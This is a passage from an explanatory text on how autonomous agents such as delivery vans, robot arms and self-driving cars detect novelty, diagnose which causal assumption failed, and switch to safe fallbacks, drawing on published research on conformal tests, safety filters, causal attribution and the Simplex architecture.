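The formula treats normal situations as a single oval cloud around an average. If the van makes half its trips at night and half in the rush hour, the average falls between the two groups. A trip in moderate traffic could then score zero even though the van has never made one like it. Measuring the distance to the nearest stored experience avoids this problem. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a state as novel if its dissimilarity to every state experienced so far exceeds a threshold. The result depends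 heavily on how dissimilarity is measured. With plain distance, recording trip times in seconds instead of minutes would make them count 60 times as much. AESOP, a monitor for robots, compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from descriptions of a scene. An agent that knows the rules of its environment can also look for observations that break them, as some game-playing agents do.

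Robots that work from camera images often predict with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. The network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Designers therefore train several networks and use the disagreement among their predictions as a novelty score. The networks make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but often differ where they have to extrapolate.

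Unlike a residual, this score is available before the robot acts, while the planner can still choose another action. This helps because planners search for actions with good predicted results, and some results look good only because the model is wrong. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that unfamiliar combinations of state and action can produce hallucinated outcomes, which lead a learned safety policy to overestimate how safe it is.

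### Keeping a planner where its model is reliable

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) add a novelty score to the objective that a planner minimises. Their simulated robot arm pushes small particles, pushes a rope or moves a cloth to match a picture of the goal. They deliberately trained the world model on little data, then trained an autoencoder on the same images. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs its input, and it reconstructs inputs unlike its training data poorly. The reconstruction error indicates how far a predicted state is from the world model's training data.

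The planner samples many sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. The cost of a sequence is

*L* = *L*_goal + *w* × (sum of the reconstruction errors of all predicted states),

where *L*_goal is the distance between the final state and the goal, and *w* sets the weight of novelty. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, samples new ones similar to them and repeats the process.

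With the penalty, the planner's final arrangement was 7% closer to the goal for the particles, 27% closer for the rope and 42% closer for the cloth than without it. These figures come from five simulated scenes per task and use the best of four weights for each. A weight of 0.25 improves all three tasks, though the rope by only 18%. The cloth's distance from the goal varies erratically with the weight, from 5.4 at 0.25 to 8.2 at 0.375 and 6.1 at 0.5. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Jing and Boularias suggest that too high a weight makes the penalty outweigh the goal. They also acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, which rules out an unfamiliar route even when it is the best one.

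### From a score to an alarm

A score of 22.5 or 5.4 does not tell the agent how often normal situations score as high. A *conformal p-value* does. The agent sets aside *n* normal examples that it did not use to build the score, scores them, and calculates for each new observation

*p* = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose the van has set aside 99 normal trips. If four of them score at least as high as the new trip, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. If none does, *p* is 0.01, the lowest possible value with 99 trips.

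If the van raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.05 or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. As in the conformal test martingale, a normal trip is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the top five cause an alarm. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit, which shows that the rate here is exactly 5% if there are no ties. The argument holds for any score, but a useless score detects a flood no more often than it raises a false alarm. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the van would need at least 999 normal trips.

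The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 trips the van might have collected. The van has only one set, which may be what Bates and colleagues call "unlucky". If trips are independent, the mathematics of ranks implies that about one van in 20 will have a true false-alarm rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen proportion of the possible sets, though these sometimes miss more outliers.

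An unlucky calibration set also shifts every later p-value in the same direction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in testing many observations at once. Bates and colleagues examine its effect on Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values into one verdict. If an agent combines three times as many p-values as it has calibration examples, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of alarms that are false, remains valid despite the dependence.

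All of this requires the normal scores and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, which the martingale also requires. If the van calibrates in summer and drives in winter, ordinary winter trips may score higher than ordinary summer ones. If 30% of them exceed the fifth-highest summer score, the van will raise false alarms on 30% of normal winter trips, even though the formula gives a limit of 5%.

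The method does not limit missed alarms, because that requires examples of danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates a robot's safety filter on held-out unsafe actions. With at least 19 such actions, the filter can limit the probability of accepting a new unsafe action to 5%. This again assumes exchangeability, so the new unsafe action has to come from the same distribution as those used for calibration.

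*Adaptive conformal inference* does not require exchangeability. It adjusts the threshold after every observation, raising it if the score exceeded it and lowering it slightly if not. Over time, the share of scores above the threshold approaches the chosen target for any sequence of data. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the errors may all occur during an unusual event such as a flood. If the agent also uses the threshold to trigger alarms, persistently high scores will raise the threshold and make alarms rarer.

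### Novelty that matters to the task

Some novelties need no response. Boult and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a simulated cart that an agent pushes left or right to keep a pole upright. Changing the gravity or the length of the pole over a wide range did not affect the performance of an agent that still assumed the old values. A constant sideways force made it perform worse, because the force changes which push is best.

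They therefore measure novelty separately from *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent would. A novelty with almost no regret is "managed", and the agent can ignore it. Novelty also depends on what the agent can sense. A change in the world that leaves the observations looking normal is "imperceptible", and a faulty sensor, such as the van's bad clock, can produce a "faux" novelty when nothing in the world is new. An agent rarely knows its regret in advance, so a practical detector needs a substitute for it.

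For self-driving cars, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the planner's own cost. Suppose the car predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will stay in its lane, and it turns instead. The prediction is wrong whichever way the vehicle turns, but only a turn into the car's path makes the plan worse. The detector works as follows:

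1. The prediction network samples many possible movements of each nearby road user.
2. The planner calculates the cost of its plan under each sample. The cost rises, for example, as a collision comes closer.
3. As events unfold, the detector compares the observed cost with the sampled ones and raises an alarm if it ranks among the highest.

The planner needs these costs anyway, so the comparison adds less than 0.1 milliseconds.

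Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in, say, the top 5% of the predicted distribution. Suppose the detector draws 59 samples from that distribution and raises an alarm only if the observed cost is at least as high as all of them. A false alarm can happen only if all 59 samples fall below the top 5%, so its probability is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The researchers prove a similar limit for missed anomalies, but the two limits always add up to 100%, so only one can be small.

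The detector was tested on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving based on recorded traffic. People had labelled 3.5% of these as containing a prediction error that mattered. The comparisons included a likelihood detector, which reacts to any movement the network considered improbable, and a worst-case detector, which reacts whenever a hostile driver could cause a collision.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed failures |
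|---|---|---|
| Cost-based, best threshold in hindsight | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Cost-based, set to keep false alarms below 5% | 3.4% | 28.8% |
| Cost-based, set to keep misses below 5% | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Worst-case, best threshold in hindsight | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood, best threshold in hindsight | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Because errors that matter are rare, only about 28% of alarms would be real even at the best cost-based setting, compared with 6% for the likelihood detector.

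The third row breaks its 5% limit because the limit applies to the top 5% of predicted costs, while the labels mark what people considered harmful errors. The threshold that best matched the labels, identified in hindsight, was roughly the top 35%. The detector also missed errors when the network's predictions were spread so widely that a bad outcome did not rank as surprising.

In a further trial, the car followed a ten-second plan and replanned only after an alarm. It replanned every 3.6 seconds on average when following another vehicle and every 5.2 seconds when stopping at a light. Farid and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept and do not report how well the car drove.

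### Harmless surprises and familiar-looking dangers

UNISafe, a safety filter introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a state as unsafe when an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) argues that this can keep a robot out of unfamiliar regions where nothing is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, saw this with a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest accidents of the filters they compared, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

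The same score made the opposite error on a simulated car, where it missed a real change. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The training data covered the positions and headings in the zone well, so the networks made similar predictions, all of them wrong. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle, but the plain prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

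Cao and Bansal's filter uses prediction error. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius around the next predicted state, and the filter judges safety by the worst state within that radius. Larger errors widen the radius and make the robot more cautious, whereas raising an alarm's threshold can silence it. The filter steered the car clear of the obstacle. In replays of a real robot arm tipping a tomato into a bin from delayed images, it rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. But the filter can only react, because the error appears after the car is already sliding. An agent therefore has reason to use disagreement before it acts and prediction error afterwards.

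A world model may compress a safe state and a dangerous one into the same latent state, and no score calculated from that latent state can then distinguish them. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the *overlap*, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions lie in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least those 200 to refuse every unsafe action in the data. In their navigation task, a second encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. Such an encoder can recover information the world model discarded, but only if the camera recorded it.

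### When the record of normal goes out of date

A monitor's record of normal behaviour describes the period in which its designers collected it. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that try to predict, before a run ends, that a robot arm will fail. The arms' policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers measured how often a monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would give 50%. On recorded runs of real arms, a monitor left unchanged after training did so 62% of the time on the task it had learned and 54% of the time after a switch to another task or policy version.

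Their alternative, SFF, keeps most of the monitor's neural network fixed and refits the last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. It adjusts the alarm threshold separately, and only after successes, because an alarm is false only if the run succeeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These adjustments balance when one success in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target rate. When Jadhav and colleagues let failed runs move the threshold too, correct alarms raised it, and the monitor caught 29% of failures instead of 94%.

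The simulation tests changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position or the wear on the robot without signalling the change to the monitor. SFF's false-alarm rate was 0.082 to 0.089 across the sets of tasks, against 0.082 to 0.232 for a monitor with a fixed alarm band. When lighting and objects changed together, SFF's rate rose to between 0.19 and 0.37, and the frozen monitor did somewhat better, at 0.14 to 0.28. This condition is called compound drift, although the change was sudden. Between 45% and 78% of runs failed under it, so SFF had fewer successful runs to use in correcting its threshold.

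SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four of five simulated test sets, though only by two to five percentage points. On the real arms, SFF averaged 66% after a switch, against 54% for the frozen monitor. The two were level for the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF was at 71% and the frozen monitor at 51%. Before any switch, SFF was worse, at 56% against 62%. A monitor that retrained itself from scratch whenever a drift test raised an alarm ranked failures worse than the frozen one on every simulated set.

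The Mahalanobis distance from past successes uses no record of failures. It scored best in the comparison on one test set, at 81%, but was among the worst on another, at 66%. How well unfamiliarity predicts failure evidently depends on the task.

The real-arm results come from replayed recordings, with too few calibration runs to measure false alarms. Alarms never stopped a run in the recordings, so SFF always received the outcome. A deployed robot that stops at every alarm would not find out whether the stopped runs would have succeeded, so it would lose the evidence it needs to correct its threshold.

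## Working out which causal assumption has failed

The van's 24-minute trips could be due to heavier traffic, a lower speed limit or a clock that logs arrivals 6 minutes late, and an alarm does not tell it which. To see how the three differ, suppose the van's average speed depends on the traffic as follows:

speed = 60 − 0.4 × density,

where speed is in km/h and density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road. At the usual density of 50, the van averages 40 km/h and covers its 12 km in 18 minutes. Its speed falls to 30 km/h, and the trip takes 24 minutes, if density rises to 75 or if a lower limit cuts the constant from 60 to 50.

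The van might respond by leaving at a quiet hour, when density is 25. If the extra traffic appears only at the usual hour, the three causes lead to different results.

| Cause | Logged time, usual hour | Logged time, quiet hour | Actual time, quiet hour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density rises to 75 | 24 min | 14.4 min | 14.4 min | Leave at the quiet hour |
| Constant falls to 50 | 24 min | 18 min | 18 min | Compare other routes |
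| Clock 6 minutes late | 24 min | 20.4 min | 14.4 min | Repair the clock and keep the plan |

An agent that only raises its expected trip time from 18 to 24 minutes will correctly predict the logged trip times at the usual hour in all three cases. But it won't be able to predict how long a trip at the quiet hour would take, because that depends on which part of its model has failed.

### One mechanism per variable

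A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The van's graph is density → speed → logged time. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, so density is the only parent of speed. If the arrows form no loops and the graph leaves out no common causes, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of readings, is a product with one mechanism for each variable:

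*P*(density, speed, logged time) = *P*(density) × *P*(speed | density) × *P*(logged time | speed).

The vertical bar means "given". For any number of variables, the rule is

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = product of *P*(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ) over all *i*.

Heavier traffic changes only the first of the van's factors, a lower limit changes only the second, and a faulty clock changes only the third.

The reverse order, *P*(logged time) × *P*(speed | logged time) × *P*(density | speed), describes the same data equally well, but heavier traffic changes all three of its factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations are at different altitudes in the two countries, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. A rule learned in one country for predicting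 temperature from altitude therefore also works in the other, which is not true of a rule for predicting altitude from temperature.

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that mechanisms are normally independent, so changing one does not change the others. This leads them to the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. If this is right, an agent can search for the few factors that changed and keep the rest of its model.

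The hypothesis can fail when one event changes several mechanisms. A snowstorm, for example, keeps some drivers at home and also slows the rest at any given density, so it changes two factors in the van's model. Adding snow to the graph as a parent of both density and speed reduces this to a single change in the weather, but only if the van has seen enough snow to learn both effects. A hostile person can change as many mechanisms as they like. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) points out that learning is impossible if changes can be arbitrary.

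### Testing each mechanism

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, locate a change by testing one factor at a time. They label each observation "old" or "new", then test whether the label still carries information about a variable once its parents are taken into account. If it does, that variable's mechanism has changed. The van would make three comparisons:

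1. It compares traffic density before and after the change.
2. It compares speeds before and after on trips with the same density.
3. It compares logged times before and after on trips with the same speed.

If the limit has fallen, only the second comparison shows a difference. If the clock is wrong, only the third comparison does, because the log now records 18-minute trips at 40 km/h as 24 minutes.

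The comparisons depend on a good estimate of when the change happened, since a wrong date mixes old and new trips. They also need old and new trips made under similar conditions. If density was always between 45 and 55 before the change and always between 70 and 80 after it, the van has no comparable trips and must rely on its straight-line formula. With little data, the tests may miss a real change. Schölkopf and colleagues call this kind of test notoriously difficult on finite samples. False positives also add up. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will wrongly implicate at least one mechanism 14% of the time.

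### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

Sometimes more than one mechanism has changed, and the agent needs to know how much each one matters. Suppose density has risen to 75 and the constant has also fallen to 50. The van's speed is then 20 km/h and the trip takes 36 minutes, 18 more than before. Budhathoki and colleagues divide such a total as follows:

1. Estimate every mechanism twice, from the old data and from the new.
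2. Start with the old model and replace its mechanisms one by one with the new ones.
3. After each replacement, calculate how much the target, here the average trip time, has changed.
4. Repeat for every possible order of replacement and average each mechanism's contributions.

The average is the mechanism's *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Order matters because the changes interact. If the van replaces the density mechanism first, the trip goes from 18 to 24 minutes, and the new speed rule then adds another 12. In the reverse order, the speed rule adds 6 and density adds 12. Each mechanism's average is therefore 9 minutes. If the clock were also 3 minutes late, it would add 3 in every order, so its Shapley value would be 3.

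Shapley values always add up to the total change, but they do not predict what a remedy would achieve. Undoing either change would cut the trip from 36 minutes to 24, saving 12 minutes, even though each change has a Shapley value of 9. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses this kind of attribution to rank mechanisms before choosing where to intervene. A high rank is a reason to examine a mechanism, but the agent should still simulate each possible action in its corrected model.

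The target can also be the agent's own performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes a drop in a model's accuracy to the mechanisms behind it, and proves that its method attributes none of the drop to a mechanism whose change never affects performance. Farid and colleagues' detector uses the planner's cost for the same purpose, to ignore prediction errors that do not affect the plan.

The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism. According to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), exact Shapley values for 20 mechanisms require estimates for about a million combinations. Replacing the mechanisms in a single order, from causes to effects, requires only 19. But on the van's 36-minute trip, that shortcut would assign 6 minutes to density and 12 to the speed rule, purely because density is replaced first.

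Budhathoki and colleagues measured accuracy in simulations with two to five variables, where one variable was the sum of the others plus noise. Each changed mechanism moved the average by one to five units. With 500 observations and linear regression, the correct type of model for these data, the errors in the Shapley values added up to 0.29 units on average. Gradient-boosted trees, which do not assume a linear relationship, were less accurate, and their errors grew with the size of the change. This was an easy test because the effects added up, so the order in which mechanisms were replaced made no difference.

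They also gave the method the correct graph. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still assumes a correct graph. If the van's graph had no arrow from density to speed, the van would mistake the effect of heavier traffic for a change in the speed rule and look for another route when it only needed to leave at a different hour. Budhathoki and colleagues leave open how much smaller errors in a graph distort the result. Their real-data example, on income differences between American men and women, cannot settle this because nobody knows the correct attribution.

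### Learning causes from change

Changes can also help an agent find the causal graph. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced *invariant causal prediction*, which identifies direct causes of a chosen variable by comparing data from different environments. A prediction based on all the direct causes should work equally well in every environment, as long as the mechanism that produces the chosen variable stays the same.

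Suppose the van wants to know what determines its speed. It has records of density and of energy use per kilometre, which depends on speed, load and wind. Its two environments are term time and the school holidays, when there is less traffic. The method works as follows:

1. Take every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit one regression to all the data and calculate the residuals.
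3. Reject the set if the average or the spread of the residuals differs between environments.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

| Candidate set | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Rejected | The van is faster in the holidays |
| Energy use | Rejected | The same energy use goes with higher speeds in the holidays |
| Density | Kept | Density affects speed in the same way all year |
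| Density and energy use | Kept | Speed affects energy use in the same way all year, so the combination is stable too |

Only density appears in both remaining sets, so the van reports it as a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes is among the remaining sets at least 95% of the time. When it is, any variable that appears in every remaining set must be a true cause, so the probability of reporting a false cause is at most 5%.

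This guarantee requires that speed depend on its causes in the same way in every environment. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both speed and its candidate causes, and the version above assumes straight-line relationships. The van must also not define its environments by how fast it drove. Dividing trips by an alarm that slow trips trigger comes close to doing that, so the school calendar is a safer way to divide them.

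After a cut in the speed limit, even the set containing density should fail the test. If density is already known to be the only cause of speed, this failure suggests that the speed rule has changed or a new cause has appeared. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows the target's mechanism to change in a limited number of environments.

In simulations covering 100 types of causal system, the method kept false selections at or below 5%, whereas every alternative exceeded 40% in some cases. It was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 of the 100 types, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

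Peters and colleagues also tested the method on data for 6,170 yeast genes, taken from 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. The task was to predict which other genes a deletion would affect, without using data from that deletion. The method made eight predictions that they could check, and six were correct. Random guesses would be right about 9% of the time, and only one or two of each alternative method's top eight predictions were correct. When they relaxed a requirement on how well the model had to fit, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. An agent can put some trust in a cause that the method reports, but should not conclude that a variable has no effect because the method leaves it out.

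With only one environment, the method reports no causes. Perry and colleagues also rely on change, but they score entire graphs, favouring the one in which the fewest mechanisms have to change between environments. When traffic grows, density → speed needs one change and speed → density needs two, so the first graph scores better. They prove that their method finds the correct graph with high probability if changes are sparse.

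An agent may be able to estimate which mechanisms changed without first learning the whole causal graph. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) describes methods that do this and extends the approach to variables that the agent can't observe directly.

Operators of large software systems need such methods because they rarely have a complete graph. In a microservice system, many small programs call one another, so one fault can slow dozens of them. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) compares nine methods for learning causal graphs and 21 for finding root causes on a shared benchmark, RCAEval. It cautions that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance on real systems, which also applies to the simulations above.

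### When the agent has to probe

Different causal explanations can fit the same observations equally well. Schölkopf and colleagues note that countries with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, might affect both. Without further assumptions, data on storks and births alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing the number of storks would show whether storks affect births.

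The van has the same problem if it cannot measure density. Heavier traffic and a lower speed limit would both make the average trip 24 minutes at the usual hour. If trip times also vary by the same amount in both cases, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and more trips at that hour would add no evidence. To tell the two causes apart, the van has to *probe*, which means taking an action partly to learn from the result.

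The agent should start with the evidence that is easiest to get. The times on the shop's receipts can rule out a faulty clock, and a camera that reads the speed-limit sign might distinguish a lower limit from heavier traffic. If neither the sign nor the map helps, the van can make a trip at the quiet hour, which should take 14.4 minutes if the cause is heavier traffic and 18 if it is a lower limit. If quiet-hour trip times have a standard deviation of 1.8 minutes, these predictions are two standard deviations apart, and choosing the one nearer the observed time will be wrong about 16% of the time.

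The value of the probe depends on how the van would use the result. Suppose the two causes are equally likely and a back road always takes 16 minutes. Without a probe, the main road at the quiet hour would take 16.2 minutes on average, so the van should choose the back road. If it knew the cause, it would take the main road at the quiet hour in the first case and the back road in the second, for an average of 15.2 minutes. Perfect information would therefore save an average of 0.8 minutes per trip compared with always taking the back road.

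One probe provides about two-thirds of that. The best rule is to move to the quiet hour if the probe takes less than 16 minutes. If traffic is the cause, the van does so 81% of the time and saves 1.6 minutes per trip. If the limit is the cause, it does so by mistake 13% of the time and loses 2 minutes. The average gain is

½ × 0.81 × 1.6 − ½ × 0.13 × 2 ≈ 0.52 minutes per trip.

If the probe takes the van out of service for 30 minutes, the van recovers that time after about 58 trips. A second probe saves only another 0.14 minutes per trip, so recovering the time it takes requires more than 200 trips. If the van can probe by making an ordinary delivery at the quiet hour, it loses almost no time.

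A badly chosen probe can miss the change. Suppose a lane closure has made each extra vehicle slow the traffic more, so the formula is now 60 − 0.6 × density. At a density of 50, the trip again takes 24 minutes. On an empty road it takes 12, as it did before the closure, so a probe at three in the morning would not detect the change. In heavy traffic, with a density of 75, the van would slow to 15 km/h instead of the 30 the old formula predicts.

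Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention*, present an online detector that chooses which intervention to make. They assume the agent knows the causal graph, all relationships are linear and only one of the model's parameters has changed. At each step, the agent can intervene by fixing one variable at a chosen value. If the effect of one variable on another has changed, fixing the first at a high value magnifies the difference, while fixing the second cuts it off from its causes and hides the change. The detector estimates from recent data which intervention is most informative and usually chooses it, but sometimes picks one at random in case the estimate is wrong.

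When false alarms are very rare, the method's detection delay follows the same formula as the CUSUM's, except that *I* is now the information per observation under the best probe. In simulations with 4, 6 and 12 variables, detection was faster with adaptive probes than with random probes or none. An application to ocean chemistry gave similar results, but Xu and Zhang generated its data from published parameters, so it doesn't test the method against errors in a real graph.

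Larger values make their probes more informative, but Xu and Zhang leave open how to balance this against a higher cost. The van's probe is also worse than theirs at isolating one cause, because the van cannot set the traffic density. It can only choose an hour, and the quiet hour may also bring darkness, roadworks or a night-time speed limit, any of which might explain a slow trip.

### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

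An agent trained on so many situations that it can cope with change would still have learned a causal model, as Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their setup, the agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without further training.

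If the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, those decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

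The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the van is choosing between the main road at the quiet hour, which normally takes 14.4 minutes, and the back road, which takes 16. The van is told that, with probability *q*, speeds on the main road will be 10 km/h lower. An optimal van switches to the back road when *q* passes 0.44. An observer who knows the two normal times can then divide the 1.6-minute difference between them by 0.44 to find that the lower speed adds about 3.6 minutes. The observer can recover the rest of the model by repeating this with other changes.

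The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent performs well under a very wide range of changes, affecting every relevant variable. Robustness to fewer changes may require only part of the causal model.
- At least some changes alter which decision is best.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment on which its payoff depends. This suits a van whose choice of route has no effect on traffic, but excludes a robot that pushes boxes. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, and the title of a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims such an extension.
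- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The theorem does not imply that any existing agent meets these conditions, or that more training will produce one that does. If the training data do not contain enough information to identify the causal model, training cannot make the agent robust in this sense. The agent also does not have to store an explicit graph. Its decisions contain the same information, but extracting it may require observing them under a great many changes.

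Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any change of this kind, provided it knows what has changed. In practice, the van has to work out what has changed from its alarms, tests and probes, and it may have to act before it has finished.

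## Switching from routine control to a safe fallback and a new plan

The van often has to act before it knows which assumption has failed. Suppose re-planning costs it 5 minutes and, if the road has changed, the new plan will save 60 minutes over the next few weeks. If *p* is the probability that the road has changed, re-planning pays on average when

60 × *p* > 5,

which means when *p* exceeds about 8%. On the nine trips in the CUSUM example, with one change per 100 trips on average, Shiryaev's test puts *p* at 7% after the fourth trip and 22% after the fifth. By this rule the van re-plans after the fifth trip, whereas the CUSUM raises its alarm only after the ninth.

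By the same arithmetic, if pulling over delays the van by 2 minutes and would prevent a crash as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, it is worthwhile once the probability of that crash exceeds 0.02%. The van may therefore need to switch to a safe fallback long before it has good reason to re-plan.

The rule compares re-planning now with never re-planning, but the van can also wait for more evidence. Suppose the 60 minutes are spread over 20 trips, at 3 minutes each, and the next trip is certain to show whether the road has changed. Waiting loses 3 minutes if the road has changed and saves 5 minutes of planning if it hasn't, so the van should wait unless *p* exceeds 63%. A single trip is rarely that conclusive, so the best threshold for re-planning is usually between 8% and 63%.

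### A second threshold for switching back

An unnecessary new plan may cost more than the time spent making it. Suppose the new route loses 20 minutes over the same period if the old road has not changed. The van then gains by switching when

60 × *p* − 20 × (1 − *p*) > 5,

or when *p* exceeds 31%. Switching back costs another 5 minutes, so it pays only when

20 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p* > 5,

or when *p* is below 19%. Between 19% and 31%, the van should stay on whichever route it is using.

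If switching took no time, both thresholds would be 25%. But if the van used 25% for both and *p* went from 33% to 24%, 27%, 23%, 32% and 24% on successive days, it would change routes six times and spend 30 minutes planning. With separate thresholds, it would change once. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds *hysteresis*. The thermostat's gap between 19 and 21 degrees likewise stops the boiler from switching on and off every minute.

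The lower threshold is useful only if evidence keeps arriving. Once the van has left the main road, *p* may stay at 33% indefinitely unless the van receives traffic reports or occasionally takes the old route.

### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha describes the Simplex architecture, which lets a system use a sophisticated controller without having to trust it. In normal conditions, the system runs on a complex controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify. The fallback is a simple controller that performs less well, but engineers can prove what it will do. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

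Suppose the van is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The switch checks the situation every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check, which takes the van 1.5 metres closer and raises its speed to 15.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 23.1 metres. The switch must therefore hand over to the simple controller when the obstacle is 24.6 metres away, even if the complex controller is about to steer around it.

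Simplex can protect the van before any diagnosis because the switch does not depend on why the complex controller might be wrong. However, the fallback relies on its own causal assumptions. If ice halves the braking force, a van that starts braking at the calculated distance will hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The complex and simple controllers should also fail for different reasons, as in Sha's example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

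Simplex also depends on knowing the system's state, which is a problem when the unreliable part is the one that estimates it. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied a simulated aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway using a neural network and a wing-mounted camera. For each of about a million starting positions and headings, they calculated whether the network would steer the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. They repeated this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover. They then trained a classifier on 240,000 images, labelled "safe" or "dangerous" according to these results, and used it to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

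At a new time of day, and at two airports that were not in the training data, the classifier caught between 90% and 97% of dangerous images. Because it misses some, a switch that relies on it has no safety guarantee. However, the classifier learned that images from near the edge of the runway were mostly dangerous by day but not at night, when the runway lights helped the network locate the aircraft. A novelty score would not show this difference.

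### Keeping several ways out open

A fallback has to remain possible until the agent decides to use it. This is difficult when a large language model makes the decision, because it may take several seconds to answer while the robot keeps moving. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a robot monitor designed around this delay. In the main simulation, a delivery drone flies towards a landing site but could land in a parking lot or an open field instead.

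AESOP's fast detector uses a small language model to turn a description of each new scene into an embedding, then compares it with the closest embeddings in a store of normal scenes. It raises an alarm if the new scene matches the store less closely than about 95% of the normal scenes match the rest of the store. The alarm shows only that the scene is unusual, so a larger, slower language model then reads the description and decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of the fallbacks.

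Meanwhile, a controller keeps the options open:

1. Every tenth of a second, it plans a normal path and a recovery path to each alternative site, looking four seconds ahead.
2. It requires all these paths to begin with the same action, so the drone's next move never rules out the recovery paths.
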